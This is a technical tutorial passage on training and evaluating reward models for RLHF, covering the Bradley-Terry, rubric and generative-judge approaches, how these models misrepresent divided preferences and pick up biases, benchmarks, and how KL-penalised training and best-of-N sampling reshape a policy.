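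Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely because an earlier summarisation project had found that its raters and researchers had different ideas of quality. They trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. The models were also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When raters made minimal edits to improve a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1 percent).

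Policies trained on these scores wrote better summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Ranking four replies gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so each prompt provided many comparisons with little extra work. But each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the network scored each reply only once.

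They also tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of its own raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model was 69.6 percent accurate for the fifth group, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups it was trained on. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned applied to other raters hired for the same project, but it is weaker evidence about people outside the project.

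An accuracy of 72 percent is close to the 73 percent rate at which raters agreed with each other. A model could exceed that rate by always predicting the majority's choice. If two independent raters agree on 73 percent of pairs, such a model would match a single rater between 73 and 84 percent of the time. It would score 73 percent if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84 percent if every pair is equally contentious.

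Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two replies. Preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both together largely fixed this, especially in larger models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. Agreement may have been as low as 63 percent partly because the researchers selected raters by the quality of their writing, not by which replies they chose.

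The researchers also checked calibration, because the scores would serve as rewards. Models trained only on helpfulness predicted probabilities that very closely matched how often raters made each choice, while models trained on both qualities were slightly underconfident. The researchers had already removed ties and the weakest preferences from the test data, so these tests do not cover the closest pairs.

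### Rankings, joint comparisons and distributions

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats each pair as a separate observation. The Plackett-Luce model instead gives a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, where the judge picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. With the scores above, the probability of the order escalate, look up, refuse, refund is

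0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.31

Each factor is a softmax over the actions that remain. With two items, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Another variant uses the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the lookup scores 1 higher than the refusal, a margin of 1 would raise the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training would push the scores further apart. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit diminished with scale.

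A pairwise preference model reads both replies together and outputs the probability that the first is better. It can compare details directly, such as which of two replies quotes the shop's refund policy correctly. It also does not have to assume that each reply has one fixed score, which is not always true of real preferences. But its answer may depend on which reply comes first, so developers often run it in both orders and average the results. Ranking many candidates also takes more runs. Scoring 16 replies separately takes 16 runs, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 in both orders.

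Other reward models output a distribution over scores. For example, a model can predict a mean and a standard deviation for each reply. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the probability of preferring i is

P(i over j) = Φ((mᵢ − mⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²))

where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the lookup beats the refusal with probability 0.76. If the refusal's standard deviation were 3, because some raters approve of it and others strongly object, the probability would fall to 0.62. A model can also give a probability to each mark on a five-point scale, which separates a reply that everyone finds average from one that divides opinion. A wide distribution may mean that raters disagree or that the model has seen too few similar cases, and developers need to know which before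 they act on it.

### Judges that write a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two replies, followed by a verdict. Developers give it the request, the replies and instructions for judging them. In the simplest version, the model has no special training for this task. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to write a short explanation, then answer A or B, or C for a tie, without favouring the longer reply or the one that comes first.

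Developers can also train the judge with reinforcement learning. The training system samples several critiques for each pair of replies and rewards those whose verdict matches the human label. But a judge that guesses is right half the time, so a critique with bad reasoning often gets the full reward.

Human critiques can help train a judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a judge on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human-written critiques, and trains a separate model to check the judge's critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that judges trained with human critiques as well as verdicts outperformed judges built on the same base model and rewarded only for their verdicts.

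Researchers disagree about whether generative judges are better than scalar reward models. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. Model size may explain part of the difference. In tests reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The role of size is not established, because the models in such comparisons often also differ in training data and starting model.

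Generative judges also use more compute, because they write a critique for every judgement, whereas a scalar model only reads the text once. Each verdict is only one sample, so developers have to generate several critiques to estimate the probability that the judge prefers a reply.

### Comparisons labelled by AI

A language model can also provide the labels for an ordinary preference model. Developers write down principles, such as "choose the reply that is less likely to help someone commit fraud". They give a language model a prompt, two replies and one of the principles, and ask which reply better follows the principle. The probabilities the model gives to the two answers can serve directly as the label μ. If it gives the lookup 0.8 and an immediate refund 0.2, the loss is lowest when the lookup's score exceeds the refund's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The rest of training is the same as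 with human labels.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, made this approach well known. The researchers used human comparisons to train an assistant to be helpful and AI feedback to train it to be harmless. AI labels are cheap, and developers can change the principles without hiring new raters. However, the labelling model's mistakes tend to be systematic. Collecting more labels averages out the random errors of individual people but does not correct a bias that a model repeats across its labels.

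### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Besides learned preference models, language models now get rewards from tasks whose results can be checked or graded against a rubric. Reinforcement learning on such tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The researchers trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super on five sets of expert-written tasks, one set at a time. Training on the software engineering set raised the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9 to 92.1 percent.

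NVIDIA still uses preference models to judge the general quality of conversation. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the company trained a judge by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The training data included human preferences from the public HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from a website where users compare chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same type of judge. The judge reads the conversation and two replies, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of the replies, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

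For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the company trained a new judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning, which made the policy's training much faster. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the earlier recipe compared the policy's replies with one another in a cycle. The new one compares every reply to a prompt with the same fixed reply from another open model, Gemma 4 31B, so a reply no longer gets a better result just because its neighbour in the cycle was weak. The judge also scores the replies on several rubrics, and the reward uses the average of those scores instead of one overall score. The company collected new preference data for this training, so its process still uses human comparisons.

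A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular task. The instructions for writing one in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) divide the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls that cover common mistakes. A language model then judges each criterion separately. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge gives each criterion a mark from 0 to 4. The system divides the mark by 4 to get a score s between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with importance weights w:

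R = Σ w × s / Σ w, summed over the criteria

Suppose the rubric for a refund case has weights of 3 for checking the order before paying, 2 for explaining the decision correctly and 1 for being brief. A transcript with marks of 4, 2 and 4 scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 0.83. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a meaningful zero, given to a transcript that meets none of the criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric half the weight in its reward and divides the rest among format, citations and the use of search.

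Rubrics can be used together with preference data. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and uses human comparisons to reward it. The model receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads a fixed judge to score the preferred reply higher, and 0 if the scores are tied or reversed. It is given the task but not the replies, so it cannot tailor the criteria to the preferred one. People's choices influence the reward through criteria that a developer can read and correct.

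Some developers use both kinds of reward together. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines rubrics with a preference model trained on millions of votes between pairs of images. Users of deployed image generators supply these votes continuously by comparing images made from their own prompts.

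## Where preference models misrepresent what people prefer

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per behaviour is enough to explain people's comparisons. Real comparisons often break this assumption, because raters disagree about what matters and because majorities can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Training still produces a score for every behaviour, and readers can't tell from the scores alone that the assumption has failed.

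### What training recovers when the assumption fails

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit to the observed preferences. They split the average loss into a constant and a KL divergence:

average loss = constant + weighted average of KL(observed ‖ fitted) over the compared pairs

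For each pair, "observed" is the probability that raters prefer the first behaviour, and "fitted" is the model's prediction of that probability. The weight is how often the pair appears in the data, so common comparisons influence the scores more than rare ones.

The fit can be exact only if each behaviour has a positive number h such that

odds that i beats j = h(i) / h(j)

The score is then the logarithm of h. Under this condition, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a lookup beats a refusal 2 to 1 and a refusal beats an immediate refund 2 to 1, the lookup has to beat the refund 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time.

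One way to get data of this kind is to draw the winning and losing replies independently. Suppose a shop takes every winner from a careful agent and every loser from a careless one. The careful agent looks up the order in 60 percent of cases and refuses in 10 percent, while the careless one looks it up in 20 percent and refuses in 30 percent. The lookup has an h of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the refusal has an h of 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, so the lookup beats the refusal at odds of 9 to 1. If the shop instead wrote each winner by editing the loser, the two replies would not be independent, and Pukdee and colleagues give this as a case where the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

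Cycles break the condition completely. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three actions as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up | Refund | Escalate |
| 2 | Refund | Escalate | Look up |
| 3 | Escalate | Look up | Refund |

Each rater is consistent, but as a group the raters prefer the lookup to the refund, the refund to the escalation, and the escalation to the lookup, each two times in three. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the three fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair, although the true figure is always 67 or 33 percent.

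The weights matter when raters compare some pairs more often than others. If 80 percent of the comparisons are between the lookup and the refund, and each of the other two pairs makes up 10 percent, the fit ranks the lookup first, the escalation second and the refund last. This ranking comes entirely from how often raters see each pair. The fit also predicts that the lookup beats the escalation 57 percent of the time, although raters prefer the escalation two times in three.

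More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on synthetic comparisons that either followed the Bradley-Terry model or departed from it. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the comparisons followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 when they did not. In both cases the scores moved towards the same closest fit, so the larger error came from the model's form.

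### Margins and coverage

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is right, a limited dataset may not be enough to rank behaviours correctly. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that matter, margin and connectivity. The margin is the difference between two behaviours' true scores. When it is large, a moderate estimation error will not reverse their order. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the behaviours on which the model will be tested. For example, if raters only compared lookups with refunds and refusals with escalations, the data could not show whether lookups are better than refusals.

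The researchers tested this on four public datasets. They trained a linear head on the frozen hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
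| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, so their comparisons provide little information about the general requests in the test. SHP had the smallest margins but covered those requests better. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of margin size from that of coverage, and UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model, not with people.

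In synthetic tests, connectivity fell when the losing replies were either very easy or very hard to beat. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also be poor when connectivity was high.

### Raters who want different things

Comparisons record which behaviour a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 percent of raters value a lookup at 1 and an escalation at 0, because both solve their problem and the lookup is quicker. The other 40 percent have complicated cases that only a person can solve, so they value a lookup at 0 and an escalation at 10. The average value is 0.6 for the lookup and 4 for the escalation. If every rater chooses the action they value more, the lookup wins 60 percent of comparisons, and the model scores it 0.41 higher than the escalation.

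The result changes if raters answer with Bradley-Terry noise. Members of the larger group then choose the lookup only 73 percent of the time, because they care little, and the others almost never choose it. The lookup wins 44 percent of all comparisons and ranks second. With noise, the win rates therefore reflect how strongly people feel, but only partly. If the smaller group valued the escalation at 20 instead of 10, the escalation's average value would double to 8, but the win rates would hardly change. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats preference training as voting, explain that win rates cannot reliably identify the option with the highest average value unless they are a linear function of the differences in value.

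What the model ranks first is the winner of a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when developers draw pairs uniformly, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options in the order of their Borda counts. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient for each score is zero, which means that

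Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b), summed over the other options b

The right side is the Borda count of a, up to a constant factor. With the other scores fixed, the left side increases with r(a), and adding the term comparing a with itself makes it the same increasing function of the score for every option. An option with a higher Borda count therefore always has a higher score.

Suppose 60 percent of raters prioritize customers and rank an immediate refund first, a lookup second and a refusal last. The other 40 percent worry about fraud and rank the lookup first, the refusal second and the refund last.

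| Action | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the refund | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Look up the order | 40% and 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Refuse | 40% and 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

A majority of raters prefers the refund to each alternative, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but the model scores the lookup higher. It predicts that raters prefer the lookup to the refund 58 percent of the time, when only 40 percent do. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) lists choosing the Condorcet winner among several standard requirements for voting rules that reward modelling fails to meet when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

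The Borda winner could be the right choice here, since no rater ranks the lookup last, while 40 percent rank the refund last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though the answers may be bland. But developers who fit a reward model usually have not chosen this rule on purpose.

The outcome also depends on which candidates the raters see. If refunds and lookups are equally common, the lookup ranks first only when refusals make up more than 20 percent of the candidates. If the model that writes the candidates starts producing more paraphrases of the same refusal, the refund can lose first place without any rater changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the scores can change with the measure used to decide which replies are close.

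Raters can also exploit the rule. In the example, raters who want immediate refunds could falsely report that they prefer a refusal to a lookup. If slightly more than a fifth of all raters did this, the lookup's Borda count would fall below 0.60 and the refund would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they received or a passing mistake. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need it.

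### Models that keep the disagreement

One approach is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons of Bai and colleagues, without labels showing which instructions the raters had followed. They could use the predicted distributions to identify replies on which the two goals conflict. Penalising replies with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured a reply to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

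*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to predict the share of annotators who prefer each answer. Estimating that share takes several labels per pair. If 60 percent of people prefer the lookup, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 labels and 5 with 100. A well-calibrated judge would correctly output 60 percent, but its output would be the same even if the other 40 percent cared ten times as much.

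A second approach records who gave each answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) gives each user a separate preference function. Each item has a short vector of hidden features, so the method can combine information from different users. This would let a shop see that some customers want a person and others want speed, although the shop would still have to decide how to treat a customer it knows nothing about.

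Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead fit one shared reward and one trust value, α, for each rater:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ(αₖ × (rᵢ − rⱼ))

A positive α means the rater usually agrees with the shared reward, and an α near zero means the rater's answers contain little information. When α is negative, the model reverses the rater's answers. Flipping the sign of every score and every α leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method needs a majority of reliable raters to find the right sign. In synthetic tests with such a majority, it found the right sign about 99 percent of the time. It also improved policies on four simulated control tasks.

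This works when the minority is mistaken or malicious, but not as well when people honestly disagree. In the 60/40 example, the model would assign a negative trust value to the customers who need a person and count their requests for escalation as evidence for lookups.

General preference models, which compare each pair directly, can represent a cycle, but they don't determine what a policy should do. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any other policy. For the three-way cycle above, that policy chooses each action one third of the time. In the refund example, it always pays immediately, because the refund wins a majority against both alternatives. In the 60/40 example with noiseless raters, Nash learning would choose the lookup over the escalation, as Bradley-Terry training does, because both methods receive only the win rates.

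Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for Nash learning when values lie between 0 and 1 and raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The parameter η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. For large η, the best available average value can be about η times the average value of the reply that Bradley-Terry training ranks first. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves about η/2.

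One comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, so developers must collect more information to tell them apart. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of views under certain assumptions about its structure. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long raters take to answer. The method uses a standard psychological model in which people accumulate evidence faster when the difference in value is larger, so quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences.

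### When comparisons distort outcome probabilities

Comparisons can also train a model to predict events. A judge sees two predicted outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. Bradley-Terry training then treats the model's probabilities for the outcomes, p, as the h values above:

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Suppose a parcel takes either one day or three days to arrive, with equal probability, and never two. A judge compares predictions of the arrival time and always prefers the closer one. A prediction of two days beats three days when the parcel takes one day, and beats one day when it takes three, so every prediction wins half of its comparisons. Although the judge makes no mistakes, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each prediction a probability of one third, including two days, which never occurs.

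*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated robot task. A robot arm pushes a small cube past an object it must not touch, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a description of the scene and assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes. For each scene and push, the researchers ran all 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error to get the exact frequency of each outcome. Before it was trained on comparisons, the model misestimated the probability of an accident by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

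They then trained the model on 64 comparisons for each scene and push. The probability it gave to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations rose from 0.8 percent to 39.0 percent in one run and 43.1 percent in the other. With 16 comparisons, it was already 33.1 percent. More comparisons did not help, because the model was approaching the optimum of the loss. The researchers had calculated before training that this optimum puts 37.9 percent on such outcomes.

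With the same 64 comparisons, a loss that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 0.6 percent there. In the parcel example, such a loss would rule out two-day deliveries because one day and three days never tie. This remedy requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, and developers rarely know that about human raters.

The model still usually identified the most likely outcome correctly, so its errors were mainly in the probabilities. When the robot used these probabilities to reject any push with an estimated accident risk above 23 percent, wrongly rejected pushes rose from 1.7 percent to about 13 percent. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss in performance, but that required the true outcome frequencies, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. When the penalty for an accident was nine times the reward for a success, the extra caution helped in the 64-comparison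 runs.

Part of the effect came from four physically impossible outcomes in the list. After the researchers removed them, Bradley-Terry training still put about 29 points more probability on outcomes that never occurred than the judge-aware loss did, but the average harm to decisions fell below one point. The experiment covers one task, one small model and one artificial judge. The optimum of the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the outcome frequencies, the choice of candidates and the judge, so a larger model trained to convergence on it should have the same problem.

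### Length, confidence, flattery and position

Reward models can also learn features that correlate with good answers without making them good. Suppose the preferred reply is the longer one in 70 percent of the training pairs, because thorough answers tend to be long. A model that always scored the longer reply higher would be 70 percent accurate on those pairs, close to the 72 percent that Ouyang and colleagues reported for a real reward model. Measuring its accuracy only on pairs where raters preferred the shorter reply would reveal the problem, since it would get all of them wrong.

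This kind of shortcut can override even unanimous preferences. Suppose all raters prefer a 20-word apology to a rambling 30-word one, and 90 percent prefer a 200-word explanation to either. A model whose score is a multiple of length learns to score longer replies higher because the explanation usually wins, so it ranks the rambling apology above the short one. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for some sets of reply features and some groups of raters, a linear reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or many similar losses reverses a choice that every rater made. With complete data, a Bradley-Terry model that could give each reply any score would not reverse a unanimous choice.

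A reward model can learn to reward confident tone and flattery in the same way, or because raters favour them. If raters choose a reply because it agrees with their own mistaken view, a reward model that correctly predicts their choice will score the reply higher than its quality warrants. More labels from the same raters would only reinforce this error. To measure such a bias, a developer can change one feature at a time, for example by removing the hedges from a reply while keeping its claims, and record how much the score changes.

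Pairwise judges can also favour one position. If a judge prefers the lookup with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the order accounts for 20 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, the same bias would make the judge choose the first of two equally good replies 62 percent of the time. Averaging over both orders corrects for position, but length bias has no correction that simple, because a longer reply is sometimes better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes the tendency of trained policies to write ever longer answers to length bias combined with too weak a limit on how far the policy can move.

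### Benchmarks for reward models

Benchmarks test a reward model on pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, and count how often the model scores the better reply higher. The first widely used one, RewardBench, appeared in 2024 with 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and others compare an appropriate refusal with a harmful answer.

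*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the RewardBench benchmark tended to produce worse policies when used for training. The paper introduced a larger benchmark, PPE, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 replies. PPE includes preferences from a diverse group of people, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of training.

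RewardBench 2, from 2025, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good reply out of four, which is harder than choosing between two. A model that is right on 80 percent of pairs would pick the best of four about 51 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports how well policies performed after PPO training with different reward models, and how well the same reward models worked for best-of-N sampling, which draws several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows six reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Tulu models and trained on prompts similar to those used for PPO.

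| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |

The benchmark scores differ by almost 9 points, but the results after PPO differ by less than 1, so within this group the benchmark was of little use for choosing a reward model for PPO. It was also misleading for reward models whose starting model or training prompts differed from the policy's. These scored well on the benchmark and worked well for best-of-N sampling, but the policies trained on them with PPO performed worse.

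A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how well it works in PPO training. A benchmark checks only the order of the scores, while PPO also responds to their size. Multiplying every score by ten would leave benchmark accuracy unchanged but make the reward ten times as strong relative to a fixed KL penalty. PPO also moves the policy towards replies that the benchmark does not contain. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model suits a particular policy therefore has to test it on that policy's own replies, preferably in a short training run.

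## How a preference model reshapes a policy

If developers trained a policy only to maximise a reward model's average score, the best policy would always take the highest-scoring action. The example reward model scores a lookup at 1, an immediate refund at −1, a refusal at 0 and an escalation at 2, so the agent would escalate every case.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best output lowers the average reward. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which models trained this way wrote less fluent and less varied text. Collapse matters less for a single decision, where always taking the best action may be what the shop wants, provided the scores are right.

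### The objective and its optimum

To prevent collapse, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = Σ π(a|s) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), summed over all actions a

The coefficient β sets how much average score the policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence. With β = 1, it must gain one point per nat.

The best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

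J(π) = −β Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / (π_ref(a|s) exp(r(a)/β))]

The terms π_ref(a|s) exp(r(a)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a policy:

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

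For the refund agent, the reference probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With β = 1, multiplying them by e, 1/e, 1 and e² gives 1.75, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.24. Dividing each of these by their sum, 2.16, gives the second row of the table.

| β | Look up | Refund | Refuse | Escalate | Average score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0 |
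| 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 2.05 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.44 |

At β = 1, the agent looks up the order more often than before, although escalation has the higher score. The reference policy favours the lookup by 20 to 1, and a one-point difference in score reduces those odds only to 7.4 to 1. The two actions become equally likely at β = 1/3. Lowering the sampling temperature could not make them equally likely, because it doesn't change which action is more probable.

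Adding a constant to every score changes Z but not the policy, so it does not matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The scale of the scores does matter, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. A published value of β therefore means little without the spread of the reward model's scores.

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, so training has to approach the optimum from samples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard method, which runs PPO on a penalised reward:

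r(a) − β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

At β = 1, the penalised reward for an escalation at the optimum is 2 − log(0.110/0.032), or 0.77. For a lookup it is 1 − log(0.810/0.644), also 0.77, and the other two actions have the same value. Because the penalised rewards are all equal, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing. Before that point, an action that has gained too much probability gets a below-average penalised reward, so training lowers its probability.

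### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. The update multiplies the prior odds of 20 to 1 for a lookup over an escalation by exp((1 − 2)/β). At β = 1 this factor is 0.37, the same as the Bradley-Terry odds that a judge prefers the lookup. At β = 0.25 it is 0.37⁴, or 0.018, as if the agent had updated four times on the same evidence.

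Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading explains why the penalty works. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the divergence from a target distribution that keeps much of the original model's variety. They also find it useful to separate the question of which distribution developers want from the question of how to sample from it. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from training that never reached a good one.

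The target can also come from a rule instead of a reward model. Suppose the shop forbids refunds before a lookup. The posterior then gives the immediate refund a probability of zero and rescales the rest to 0.84 for a lookup, 0.11 for a refusal and 0.04 for an escalation. The shop could get the same distribution without training by rejecting any immediate refund it samples and sampling again.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little help with choosing β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data determine the strength of the evidence, but here the developer sets it.

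If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the new policy does too, because zero times any exponential is zero. The refund agent with top-p truncation at 0.95, for example, never escalates. If it were the reference policy, escalation would still have zero probability even with a score of 1,000.

Preference training can raise a very small action probability only by a limited factor. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a bound for scores between −B and B. The optimal policy can change an action's probability by a factor of at most exp(2B/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With B = 2 and β = 1, the factor is about 55, so an action with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most about 55 in a million. If a shop wants its agent to use a tool that the reference policy almost never calls, it would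 do better to first train the agent on examples of the tool being used, then take the resulting policy as the new reference.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. With N = 4, the refund agent escalates if at least one of the four draws is an escalation, with probability 1 − 0.968⁴, or 0.12. It pays immediately only if all four draws are refunds, with probability 0.237⁴, or 0.003.

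The table compares best-of-N with the exponential optimum that has the same KL divergence.

| Method | Look up | Refund | Refuse | Escalate | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.867 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.122 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| Optimum, β = 0.66 | 0.785 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.177 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Best of 16 | 0.594 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.406 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Optimum, β = 0.37 | 0.577 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 1.41 | 0.98 |

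By construction, the optimum has the highest average score possible at its divergence, and best-of-N comes close to it here. Unlike the exponential formula, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so raising escalation's score from 2 to 100 would not change the resulting probabilities. It also cannot make any action more than N times as likely as before, while the exponential formula can multiply the probability of a rare, high-scoring action by far more if β is small.

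When no two candidates have the same score, the KL divergence of best-of-N depends only on N. Let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N u^(N−1), so

KL = average of log(N u^(N−1)) = log N + (N − 1) × average of log u = log N − (N − 1)/N

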